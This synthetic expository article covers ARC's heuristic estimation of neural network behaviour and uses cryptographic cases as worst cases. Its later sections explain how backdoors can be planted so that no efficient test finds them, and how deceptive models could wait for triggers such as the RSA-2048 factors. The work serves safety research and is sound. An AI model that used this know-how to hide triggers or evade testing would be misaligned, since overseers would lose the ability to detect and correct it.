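# Cryptographic hashes and planted backdoors as worst cases for heuristic estimation of neural networks

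## Estimating what a network does without running it

A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that estimates a mathematical quantity from arguments about it, and further arguments may overturn the estimate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the safety of AI systems, develops such estimators for neural networks. It wants to predict a network's average behaviour from its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, instead of running it on examples. Cryptography supplies the hardest cases for this approach. People design hash functions and hidden backdoors so that their outputs look unrelated to anything an outsider can measure, so an estimator that relies on measurable relationships may have none to use.

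The task is to find the average of M(x), where M is a function that turns an input x into a number and x is drawn at random from a known distribution, such as 100 fair coin flips. If M outputs only 0 or 1, the average is the probability of a 1. With 100 coin flips, an exact answer would mean adding up 2^100 cases, roughly a million trillion trillion, so in practice people estimate the average instead.

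### Sampling and rare events

The usual way to estimate the average output of M is to run it on m random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error of this estimate is the variance of M(x) divided by m. This holds for any M, even one whose code has been obfuscated, so sampling requires no understanding of the function. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use sampling as the baseline for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of neural network. They measure squared error in units of the variance, so m samples have an expected error of exactly 1/m, and a better method must achieve a lower error with the same amount of computation.

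Sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose M outputs 1 with a tiny probability p. The variance is then about p, so the typical error after m runs is about the square root of p/m. Once p falls below 1/m, that error is larger than p itself, and guessing zero does better. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) point out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that it would take about 2^256 samples to tell a probability of 2^-256 from one of 2^-512. An argument from a circuit's structure can sometimes separate the two in a feasible number of steps.

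ARC cares about this regime because catastrophic behavior ought to be rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a simple safety scheme in which a detector marks each output of a model as catastrophic or harmless. One training process searches for inputs that raise the rate of catastrophes, while another adjusts the model to lower it. Both processes need an estimate of the rate, and sampling is far too slow to provide one when catastrophes are rare. Structure can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the detector fires only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. The rate is then 10^-18. Measuring it directly would take around 10^18 runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

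Ordinary training has the same gap because it relies on sampled examples. As Wu and colleagues note, a disastrous event may never appear in the sample, and then nothing in training pushes the model away from it. ARC gives the extreme example of a model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A tester cannot write down the input that would expose this model and will not find it by random sampling.

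### Best guesses that stay open to revision

The alternative to sampling is to deduce a network's behavior from its internals, but full mathematical proof is too strict a standard. A proof has to account for every way the network's parts might interact, including ways irrelevant to the behavior in question. Proving that structure is absent is also notoriously hard. Nobody has been able to prove that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though hardly anyone doubts it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming a lack of structure by default and revising the estimate whenever someone points some structure out. Confidence in the estimate then has to come from a thorough search for structure, because no theorem rules out structure that the search missed.

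A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes an expression Y and some advice π, a string that points out structure in Y, and returns a number, written G(Y | π), as its estimate of Y. It always returns an estimate, using a default when there is no advice, whereas a proof checker reaches no conclusion about a statement if the purported proof fails.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a sum of twenty digits to illustrate how a heuristic estimator should behave. The digits are the sixth after the decimal point in each of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Without further information, the estimator treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so each contributes 4.5 and the default estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns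 it to 90. Proofs of all twenty digits bring it to 78, the exact sum. The first proof, though valid, moved the estimate away from the truth. True information improves an estimate only on average, and someone who chose which facts to supply could make the estimate steadily worse.

The example is easy because the digits hardly interact. When quantities do interact, the estimator needs a rule for handling unknown relationships between them. Christiano and colleagues call their rule the presumption of independence. Given estimates of the averages E[X] and E[Y], and no information on how X and Y relate, the estimator estimates E[XY] as E[X]E[Y]. Any other estimate would be arbitrary without a reason to expect X and Y to rise together or move in opposite directions.

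Number theorists have long reasoned this way. A whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N, which grows without limit. After a correction of about 30% for known correlations, this estimate appears to fit the data, although mathematicians had still not proved by September 2026 that there are infinitely many twin primes. According to CHIP's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), the best result at that time was that some gap of at most 186 between primes occurs infinitely often.

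The same reasoning can also fail completely. It predicts just as many pairs of primes of the form x and x + 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish error from chance variation around a sound estimate from error that arises because someone may later notice a relationship that changes the estimate altogether. The calculated probabilities cover only the chance variation.

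ARC uses the example of a small circuit, (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each input is an independent fair coin flip, 1 or 0. Each clause in brackets is true 1/4 of the time, so an estimator that treats the clauses as independent by default gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But the whole expression is true exactly when all three inputs are 1, which happens 1/8 of the time, so the estimate is half the true value.

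The clauses share x₂, and an estimator given this fact as advice can correct its estimate by splitting the problem on the value of x₂. When x₂ is 0, both clauses are false. When x₂ is 1, the clauses reduce to x₁ and x₃, which are independent, so both hold a quarter of the time. Averaging 0 and 1/4 gives 1/8. This calculation still presumes independence, but between x₁ and x₃ rather than between the original clauses.

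Shared inputs can also make the default estimate too high. Christiano and colleagues work through another three-input circuit, whose last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. Those two gates share an input. Assuming independence throughout gives a probability of 30/64, or about 47%, that the circuit outputs 1, but the true probability is 25%.

### Means, covariances and cumulants

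The naive calculation on these circuits is called mean propagation. It goes through the computation from inputs to output and keeps one number for each intermediate value, its estimated average. It adds the averages at each addition, which is always correct, and multiplies them at each multiplication, which is correct only if the two factors are uncorrelated. For example, it fails on z × z when z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Mean propagation gives 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average of z² is 1.

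Covariance propagation fixes this by also keeping a covariance for every pair of values, a number that measures how far the two move together. The average of a product is then exactly E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y). For the two clauses above, the covariance is 1/16, and adding it to the naive 1/16 gives the right answer of 1/8. But the estimator also needs the new product's covariance with every other value in the computation. These covariances depend on how three values vary jointly, which the estimator has not recorded, so it has to assume that the values are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a many-dimensional bell curve completely determined by its means and covariances.

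Cumulants extend the scheme to relationships among any number of variables. The first-order cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second-order cumulant of a pair is their covariance. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is whatever remains of E[XYZ] after subtracting all that means and covariances explain:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

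Higher orders follow the same pattern. The average of a product of k variables is a sum over every way of dividing the variables into groups, where each division contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. A cumulant is zero whenever its variables can be split into two sets that are independent of each other. Assuming that any unmentioned cumulant is zero is therefore a natural generalization of the presumption of independence.

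Cumulant propagation applies this rule to a whole network. For independent Gaussian inputs, it starts with a variance of 1 for each input and zero for all other cumulants. Each layer first takes weighted sums of its inputs, and an exact formula gives the cumulants of those sums. The layer then applies a nonlinear function to each sum. The estimator approximates that function with a polynomial and computes the new cumulants from the old ones, dropping terms beyond its limit. At the last layer, it takes the mean as its estimate.

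The limit is unavoidable because n values have on the order of n^k cumulants of order k. A layer of 256 units has about 65,000 cumulants of order two, 17 million of order three and 4 billion of order four. An estimator that kept every joint statistic of n coin flips would hold 2^n numbers, one for each possible input, so it would have no advantage over running the function on every input.

The estimator stops at some order K, so its accuracy depends on how much the omitted cumulants matter. They matter little in wide networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers. Wu and colleagues show that the squared error in these networks shrinks as 1/n^K, while the running time of their basic method grows as n^(K+1). Raising K by one therefore multiplies the running time by n and divides the squared error by n. Sampling offers the same tradeoff, but the method does better than sampling when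 the cumulants are stored more compactly.

No such result covers deliberately chosen weights. ARC does not expect plain cumulant propagation to work even on a network with a single hidden layer if the final weights can take their worst values, because the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones. Advice can help by specifying a few high-order combinations, so that the estimator tracks those and leaves the millions of others at zero. On a large circuit, this can turn an exponential calculation into a manageable one if someone knows which combinations to specify.

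Even without an adversary, cumulant propagation can also estimate a negative average for a square. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, X and Y have covariance 0.9, Y and Z also have covariance 0.9, and nobody has computed the covariance of X and Z. Setting that covariance to zero gives −1.2 as the average of (X − 2Y + Z)², which cannot be negative. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, including that it respects proofs, such as the proof that squares are never negative. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. The general heuristic estimator remains a specification, and cumulant propagation is a partial attempt to meet it.

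### The matching sampling principle

How good should an estimate from the internals be? ARC's answer is that it should do at least as well as sampling for the same computing cost, and ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there should be advice, no longer than a constant multiple of the weights themselves, such that for any error tolerance ε the estimator has three properties:

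1. It takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
3. It is mechanistic.

Sampling with 1/ε² runs already meets the first two conditions on average, so only the third, that the estimator be mechanistic, rules it out. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it offers a test case. Suppose the default estimate of a network's average output is 0, and the estimator runs the network on a hundred of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampler would conclude that the average is close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator must answer 100/2^n. Nothing it knows about the network's structure connects those hundred inputs to the rest. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, and the estimator may answer 1 only after receiving it. Banning random numbers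 would not capture the distinction, because a program could run the network on a fixed, scrambled-looking list of inputs and generalize from them as a sampler does.

The statement as given allows the advice to simply contain the answer. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input c, which serves as a question. The estimator must do well on average over random values of c, and short advice can't hold the answers for all of them. In another version, a second process must build the advice while the network trains, using a similar amount of compute.

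To argue that deduction can keep up with sampling, ARC imagines a circuit on 100 coin flips whose default estimate is 0.5 but whose true average is 0.49. That discrepancy is too large to be chance across so many inputs, and about 10,000 samples would reveal it. If it arises because gates reuse the same inputs, advice can identify the reuse, as it did with x₂. It may instead arise because only the first ten inputs matter and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Advice can then identify those inputs, and the estimator can check the combinations one by one. If it has time for only 512, it checks those, assumes an even split on the rest, and does slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC asks only that deduction match sampling. It expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

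Examples support this intuition, but nobody has proved the general principle. Wu and colleagues call their version bold because it would imply that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play a game. The principle covers every architecture and every setting of the weights, and ARC explicitly includes an "architecture" that runs arbitrary computer programs for up to a million steps, so it also covers cryptographic programs.

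### Functions that people build to look random

Three kinds of cryptographic function matter here. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given its output on a random input, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding an input that produces that output.

A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the function from one whose outputs were chosen independently and uniformly at random, even if the test can query the function on any inputs.

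A cryptographic hash function is a public recipe, with no secret key, for turning an input of any practical length into a short digest of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). Its designers aim to make it infeasible to find an input with a given digest, or two inputs with the same digest. Users commonly also treat the digests as random, even though anyone can read the recipe. Confidence in these properties rests on experience and conjecture. Nobody has proved even that one-way functions exist, and a proof would settle the open problem of P versus NP.

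A backdoor is a change that an attacker makes to a model so that it behaves differently on inputs containing a trigger the attacker knows. If the trigger is a specific 128-bit string, a random input contains it with probability 2^-128, so the backdoor barely changes the model's average output. An estimator that doesn't account for the backdoor will still get the average almost exactly right. It will also estimate a catastrophe rate of practically zero, which is accurate for random inputs but gives no assurance of safety when the attacker chooses the inputs.

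By default, an estimator assumes independence and departs from that assumption only when it detects a relationship. This seems right for an honest hash function. Christiano and colleagues apply the default to SHA-256 and get output bits that behave like fair coins, and ARC does not expect any explanation of a hash circuit to improve on treating its output as random. But the default would give the same estimate for a circuit that only resembles a hash function and contains a bias or exception that its author planted. What happens when someone designs a computation to look independent of everything the estimator can track?

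## Worked calculations on parities, hashes and planted exceptions

A computation can look random in several ways, and the default estimate is accurate for some and completely wrong for others. Small examples show the difference because the reader can compute the true averages by hand.

### An honest hash function

Nobody has proved whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256 has a digest of all zeros, and 2^256 inputs are too many to try. Christiano and colleagues make a best guess by presuming independence three times.

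SHA-256 scrambles its input with a few simple operations. When an operation's input bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, each of its output bits is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. For example, the XOR of two such bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, is 1 half the time, and so is the majority vote of three. A heuristic estimate that presumes the inputs to every operation are independent therefore gives each output bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1.

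They then treat the 256 output bits as independent of each other, so any particular input has a 2^-256 chance of an all-zero digest. Finally, they treat the digests of different inputs as independent. The chance that all 2^256 inputs miss is

(1 − 2^-256)^(2^256) ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37,

so the chance that at least one of them hits is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63.

A proof that SHA-256 never gives two 256-bit inputs the same digest would raise this estimate to 1, because the 2^256 inputs would then use up all 2^256 possible digests, including the all-zero one. Hashing one more input and getting a nonzero digest lowers the estimate by roughly 2^-257. But Christiano and colleagues would regard an argument that moved it by even 2^-128 as a major development in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers and hash functions. Lowering it that much by trying inputs one at a time would take about 9 × 10^38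 hashes. The presumption of independence is a substantive assumption, since cryptanalysts have found useful relationships in shortened versions of SHA-256.

Estimation is easier when a hash function's outputs behave as randomly as they appear to. For example, if the first output bits over all 256-bit inputs behave like 2^256 independent coin flips, their average typically differs from 1/2 by about 2^-129. The estimator can then give its default estimate of 1/2 without running the function, and be correct to about 38 decimal places. A sampler would need about 2^256 runs to do as well.

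Proof works much less well on such functions. Christiano and colleagues imagine a complicated function f that outputs 0 or 1 for each whole number and has no apparent structure. Take the claim that, for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N outputs are 1s. It is almost certainly true, because fair coin flips would practically never give so few 1s. But a proof would need to use some special structure in f, so if f has none, the claim is probably true but unprovable.

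### A parity that low-order statistics miss

A parity records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. It is easiest to handle if each bit is written as +1 or −1, because the parity is then just the product of the bits. As an illustration, take three independent fair coins x₁, x₂ and x₃, each +1 or −1, and define

u = x₁x₂, v = x₂x₃, y₁ = u·x₃, y₂ = x₁·v.

Both y₁ and y₂ equal x₁x₂x₃, so their product is always 1. To estimate E[y₁y₂], an estimator has to find the average of u·x₃·x₁·v.

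Any three of these four factors are independent fair coins. In u, x₃ and x₁, for example, the coin x₂ appears only in u, so u is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the values of x₁ and x₃. A similar argument covers the other three choices. But the product of all four factors is always 1, because each original coin appears in it exactly twice and cancels.

The cumulants show how an estimator goes wrong. In the sum over groupings that gives E[y₁y₂], every division except the one that keeps all four factors together includes a group whose cumulant is zero. What remains is

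E[y₁y₂] = κ(u, x₃, x₁, v) = 1.

An estimator that tracks cumulants only up to order three sets this term to zero, so it gives 0 when the true value is 1. This means it estimates that y₁ and y₂ agree half the time, when they always agree.

One piece of advice corrects the error: track the fourth-order cumulant of u, x₃, x₁ and v. The advice doesn't need to include its value, because the estimator can calculate it. Since v is the product of x₂ and x₃, the rule for products gives

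κ(u, x₃, x₁, v) = κ(x₁, x₂, u) × Var(x₃) = 1 × 1 = 1,

with all other terms equal to zero. The estimator therefore does not have to trust whoever wrote the advice.

A cleverer way of filling in missing statistics would not have helped. One natural candidate is the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most random distribution that fits everything known so far. Christiano and colleagues consider this rule for six variables when the estimator has the joint distribution of every five, and they do not know how to approximate the result efficiently in general. For the parity, the rule is easy to apply but gives the wrong answer. Given that every three of the four factors are independent fair coins, it treats all four as independent, so their product averages 0.

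The same construction works for any number of bits. If k − 1 values are independent fair coins and one more value is their product, any k − 1 of the k values are independent, but the product of all k is always 1. Only a statistic of order k reveals the relationship, and the number of candidate sets grows quickly. A layer of 256 values has about 175 million sets of four, 410 trillion sets of eight and 6 × 10^75 sets of 128. Advice can identify one set of 128 with 1,024 bits by listing its members at eight bits each.

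Parities are also easy to find in a circuit made only of XOR gates. An algorithm can list the inputs that contribute to each value, crossing out any that appear twice. Both y₁ and y₂ get the list {x₁, x₂, x₃}, so the algorithm finds that they are equal, which low-order statistics would not reveal. The method becomes impractical once the circuit also contains many AND gates. ANDing two parities of 50 inputs each can produce 2,500 terms, and further layers multiply the number again. SHA-256 mixes XORs with ANDs and with additions that carry from one bit to the next, so there are soon too many terms to track.

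### Two copies of one hash

The values y₁ and y₂ are the same function computed in two ways, and the same can be done with a hash function on a much larger scale. Suppose two programmers each write a version of SHA-256, and a circuit XORs the first output bits of the two versions. Each bit equals 1 half the time, so the default estimate, which treats the bits as independent, is 1/2 for the average of the XOR. But the two versions always agree, so the true average is 0.

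Default estimates depend on how a function is written, as well as on what it computes. For example, SHA-256 repeatedly uses one bit, e, to choose between two others, f and g. One programmer might write this as (e AND f) XOR (NOT e AND g), and another as g XOR (e AND (f XOR g)). Both give f when e is 1 and g when e is 0. If e, f and g are independent fair coins, the result is 1 half the time. But an estimator that treats the inputs of every gate as independent gives 3/8 for the first form and 1/2 for the second. Its estimate for the first form is wrong because it does not account for the two bracketed clauses never both being true.

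Sampling does far better here. Twenty random runs would all output zero, which would happen about once in a million tries if the default estimate were right. A mechanistic estimator can't generalize from those runs, so someone has to supply the fact that the two halves compute the same function.

This explanation is short compared with the coincidence it removes. As a rough first attempt, Christiano and colleagues suggest scoring an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed fact, minus the explanation's length. If the two bits were independent fair coins on every input, they would agree on all 2^256 inputs with probability 2^-(2^256), a surprise of 2^256 bits. A proof could match the two versions step by step through SHA-256's 64 rounds. It might be long by human standards, but it would be far shorter than 2^256 bits. Checking every input would also prove that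 the versions agree, but that proof would have 2^256 steps, each of which happened to work out, so it would leave the coincidence as large as before.

Deliberately scrambling a circuit can make a proof about its behavior very hard to find. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, when two equally long programs behave the same way, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. Christiano and colleagues argue that nobody could then efficiently prove that a scrambled circuit always gives the same output. Such a proof would distinguish the circuit from one that gives a different output on a single hidden input, which the scrambling prevents anyone from doing efficiently.

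But a short proof can still exist, because whoever did the scrambling could hand over the original program and the random choices, and a checker could repeat the process and compare the results. ARC's main version of the matching sampling principle requires only that good advice exists. Another version requires a second process to build the advice during training, and that process receives the same random choices as the training process. It could therefore keep a record of the scrambling that an outsider with only the finished network would lack.

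Unnoticed copies cause the largest errors in estimates of rare events. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a detector that flags an action only if it scores too high in 20 directions at once. If a different feature in the network controls each direction, and each feature is active 1% of the time, then assuming independence gives a flag probability of (1/100)^20, or 10^-40. If all 20 features were instead copies of one feature, the true probability would be 1/100, which is 10^38 times higher.

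### A circuit that depends on ten inputs

ARC's circuit has 100 inputs, but its output depends on only ten of them. Its average output is 0.49, and advice can explain only part of the gap between that and the default estimate of 0.5. If the outputs on all 2^100 inputs were independent coin flips, their average would typically differ from 0.5 by about 2^-51. A gap of 0.01 is about 22 trillion times as large, so chance could not plausibly account for it. Given the advice that only ten inputs matter, there are only 1,024 coin flips, and the number of 1s among them typically differs from 512 by about 16. The circuit has about 502, which is unremarkable because more than half of all functions of ten bits are at least that far from an even split.

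The dependence on ten inputs is therefore structure, and advice can describe it in about 44 bits, enough to pick out ten inputs from a hundred. ARC treats the 49% as chance with no further explanation, so the estimator has to calculate it. The advice makes this possible because each combination of the ten inputs' values determines the output for 2^90 of the full inputs. Without the advice, checking a thousand inputs would barely change the estimate.

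If the estimator runs only 512 of the 1,024 combinations, its typical error over all functions of ten bits is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a sampler that uses 512 runs. With 1,024 runs, the estimator is exact, while the sampler is still typically off by about 1.6 points.

This separation between structure and chance is less clear if someone chose the circuit for its unusual average. Suppose a training process generates a million random functions of ten bits and keeps the one whose average is furthest from 50%. That function would probably output 1 on about 42% or 58% of inputs. ARC allows the advice to include the claim that the training process selected an unlucky function, even though the estimator cannot verify this from the function itself. The process that builds the advice has access to the search, so the claim is well founded.

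ARC also considers a stricter version in which the estimator must be able to verify its advice. If the network's parameters contain b bits, the estimator would then need b times as much time. This is because choosing the most extreme of 2^b random functions increases the squared deviation from the expected average by a factor roughly proportional to b, and b times as many runs compensate for the increase. ARC doubts that the extra computation would be practical for real networks.

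### A planted exception

In every failure so far, the default gets the average wrong. A planted exception can leave the default's estimate of the average almost exactly right and still be dangerous. Suppose an attacker picks a secret 256-bit string s and computes its SHA-256 digest, t. The attacker builds a function that outputs 1 when the digest of its input equals t, and 0 otherwise.

By default, an estimator gives each 256-bit input a 2^-256 chance of matching t, so it estimates an average of 2^-256. Advice that t is the digest of some 256-bit string would double this to about 2^-255, because the string s is certain to match and the other inputs contribute about one more match on average. If the attacker had set t to all zeros instead of hashing a secret string, the estimate would remain 2^-256, and there would be a 37% chance that no 256-bit input triggers the function.

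Either way, the average is so small that the correction makes no practical difference. For events this rare, guessing zero is more accurate than sampling, so an estimator that always answered 0 would meet the accuracy standard of the matching sampling principle for any budget up to about 2^255 runs.

But the attacker knows s and can make the function output 1 whenever they like, so the average over the inputs they actually send may be 1. This problem differs from the one with two copies of a hash, where the estimate was off by 1/2, a few random runs would have exposed the error, and advice could correct it. Here, the estimate is correct for random inputs, and no feasible number of random runs would reveal the exception. A more accurate average would still not show whether someone can trigger it.

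ARC proposes estimating the chance that a red team, a group of testers who try to make a model misbehave, would succeed. An estimate might detect a one-in-a-trillion chance of success even if the testers never found a bad input. This helps when the testers' methods could conceivably work. But testers who don't know s and can't do better than guessing have about a 2^-255 chance of success per attempt.

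### The factors of RSA-2048

Christiano's model that misbehaves only on seeing the factors of RSA-2048 has the same basic problem, except that nobody knows the trigger yet. Suppose the model reads two 1,024-bit numbers, multiplies them and misbehaves if the product is RSA-2048. If RSA-2048 has two different prime factors of that length, as is standard for RSA numbers, two of the 2^2048 possible inputs trigger the misbehavior, one for each order of the factors. A random input therefore triggers it with probability 2^-2047. Treating the product's 2,048 bits as fair coin flips gives an estimate of 2^-2048, which is half the true probability, though both are practically zero.

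Even testers who understand this model completely can't fool it with a fake trigger, because it can check a proposed answer with one multiplication. This undermines one of ARC's hopes for catching deceptive models, that they will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. ARC argues that even very rare mistakes would give a deceptive model a higher estimated rate of catastrophe than a harmless one. But a model that acts only when given the correct factors can almost never make such a mistake.

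In *Low Probability Estimation*, a former ARC researcher argues that even a perfect estimate would be of little use for training this model, because the probability of catastrophe is so small that noise would obscure any attempt to reduce it. The danger would remain until someone factored RSA-2048, when the model could encounter the factors and act. The researcher writes that ARC acknowledges the problem but has proposed no solution. *ARC's research agenda*, a later commentary, likewise notes that a strategic model could choose a trigger rare enough to put the true probability below any workable threshold.

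One possible response is to let testers describe an input instead of supplying one. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes Christiano's idea of a "pseudo-input", a description of an input that a tester may be unable to write down. A tester could specify "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and training could penalize the model for what it would do on such an input. For this to work, Christiano requires that a well-behaved model be able to avoid misbehaving on any permitted description, and that for any bad model, a tester be able to find a description that exposes it.

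For the RSA model, an estimator could help by splitting the average into two parts:

P(misbehavior) = P(check passes) × P(misbehavior, given that the check passes) = 2^-2047 × 1.

The first part makes the total negligible, but the second part equals 1. Training could target the second part directly, without anyone knowing the factors.

This only works if someone can find the check inside the model. That is easy when a few lines of code multiply two numbers and compare the result, but much harder when the check is spread through millions of weights. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that attackers can plant some triggers so that no efficient test detects them. The approach can also raise false alarms, because some conditions never occur. For example, there may be no 256-bit input with an all-zero digest, in which case a model that misbehaves only on such an input never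 misbehaves.

### What would repair each estimate

The table gives the average output in each case, except in the first row, which gives the probability that a suitable input exists.

| Case | Default estimate | Truth | Advice that would help | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some 256-bit input has an all-zero SHA-256 digest | 0.63 | Yes or no, but unknown | None needed unless SHA-256 has hidden structure | A cryptanalyst who found such structure |
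| Product of the parities y₁ and y₂ | 0 | 1 | Track the fourth-order cumulant of u, x₃, x₁ and v | Anyone who lists the inputs behind each value |
| XOR of the first bits of two copies of SHA-256 | 1/2 | 0 | A proof that the copies compute the same function | The programmers, a careful reader, or whoever scrambled a copy |
| Circuit that uses 10 of its 100 inputs | 0.5 | About 0.49 | The ten inputs that matter, followed by 1,024 runs | A reader of the circuit, or a process that followed its training |
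| Function that outputs 1 only if the digest equals t | 2^-256 | About 2^-255 | For the average, almost none; for safety, the location of the check or the secret input s | A reader might find the check, but only the attacker has s |
| Model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 | About 2^-2048 | 2^-2047 | For the average, almost none; for safety, what happens if the check passes | Anyone who can find the check, even without the factors |

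## Theorems on backdoors that no efficient test can detect

An estimator could handle the RSA model by splitting the average at the hidden check, if someone could find the check. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can sometimes hide a backdoor so well that no efficient algorithm that reads the network could detect it. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to get an application approved by changing a few digits. The bank will find nothing wrong, however often it checks the classifier's accuracy on past applications.

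### The distinguishing game

The definition of an undetectable backdoor uses three procedures. Train is the honest training procedure. Backdoor is the attacker's version, which returns a network and a key. Activate uses the key to change an input slightly so that the network gives the opposite answer.

A tester then plays a game. A coin flip decides whether the tester receives a network from Train or from Backdoor, and the tester has to work out which. The tester's advantage is

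|P(answers "backdoored" when the network is backdoored) − P(answers "backdoored" when it is clean)|.

Blind guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. The backdoor is undetectable if every tester whose running time is polynomial in n has a negligible advantage, where n is a security parameter that the attacker can raise to make detection harder. "Negligible" means eventually smaller than 1/n^c for every fixed c, so 2^-n is negligible but 1/n^10 is not.

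In the black-box version of the game, the tester may only query the network, while in the white-box version it may also read every weight. White-box undetectability is the stronger property and the relevant one for heuristic estimators, because they work from the weights.

### A signature as the trigger

The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It relies on digital signature schemes, which exist if one-way functions do. In such a scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

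The backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer.

Suppose a tester could distinguish the two models by querying them. The models agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so the tester must have submitted an input with a valid signature. Anyone could then run the tester, read its queries and obtain a forged signature. If forgery is infeasible, no such tester exists. This kind of argument, called a reduction, turns any successful test into a method for breaking the underlying cryptography.

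Because of the signature, someone who has watched the company alter a thousand loan applications still can't alter another one to trigger the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor non-replicable.

Someone who reads this model's code still can't find an input on which the model differs from the original, but may notice that the code checks signatures. The construction is therefore not white-box undetectable. An estimator that finds the signature check can treat it like the check in the RSA model.

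### Backdoors in random weights

To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues used networks whose honest versions already contain many random numbers. One example is the method of random Fourier features, which produces a classifier with a single hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

The honest procedure draws each vector gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution and each shift bᵢ uniformly, then trains only the output weights wᵢ.

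The attacker follows this procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the source of the Gaussian vectors. The substituted vectors look Gaussian, except that their inner product with a secret vector s is always close to a half-integer, such as 1/2 or −3/2. Adding s to an input therefore shifts each cosine by almost exactly an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. The sum of the cosines then changes sign too, and so does the classification, unless the input was extremely close to the boundary.

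The reduction starts with vectors of unknown origin. Anyone can train output weights on top of them and give the resulting network to a tester. If the tester can tell clean networks from backdoored ones, it can be used to tell whether the vectors were truly Gaussian. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang had shown earlier that this problem, a form of "continuous learning with errors", is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers already rely on these lattice problems being hard, even for quantum computers, when they design new encryption standards. The guarantee holds even if the tester also sees the training data and the random numbers that the attacker claims to have used.

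Goldwasser and colleagues also cite evidence that families of tests including low-degree polynomials and spectral methods, which look for directions of unusual variation, fail on such vectors. This suggests that estimators that track only low-order statistics of the weights may also fail.

The other white-box construction uses a hidden layer of random rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩). The network averages these outputs and compares the result with a threshold. The attacker draws the vectors gᵢ with slightly more variance along a secret direction that has only a few nonzero coordinates. Moving an input along this direction raises the average output past the threshold. The trigger can only turn negative answers into positive ones.

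Detecting the extra variance is an instance of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). The assumption that sparse PCA is hard is based on the planted clique conjecture, which is that no efficient algorithm can detect a group of fully connected nodes hidden in a large random graph if the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of the graph's nodes.

Anyone who sees an input and its triggered version can copy either white-box backdoor, because subtracting one from the other reveals the key. The Fourier construction has a more serious weakness. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The theorem still shows that nobody can detect the tampering,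 but not that the tampering gives the attacker a power others lack.

### Backdoors in obfuscated networks

Goldwasser and colleagues had doubted that indistinguishability obfuscation, applied naively, could hide a backdoor from someone who can read the weights. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) showed that it can if clean networks are obfuscated too. In their setting, an honest company trains a network, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. An attacker does the same but adds a hidden branch before the obfuscation.

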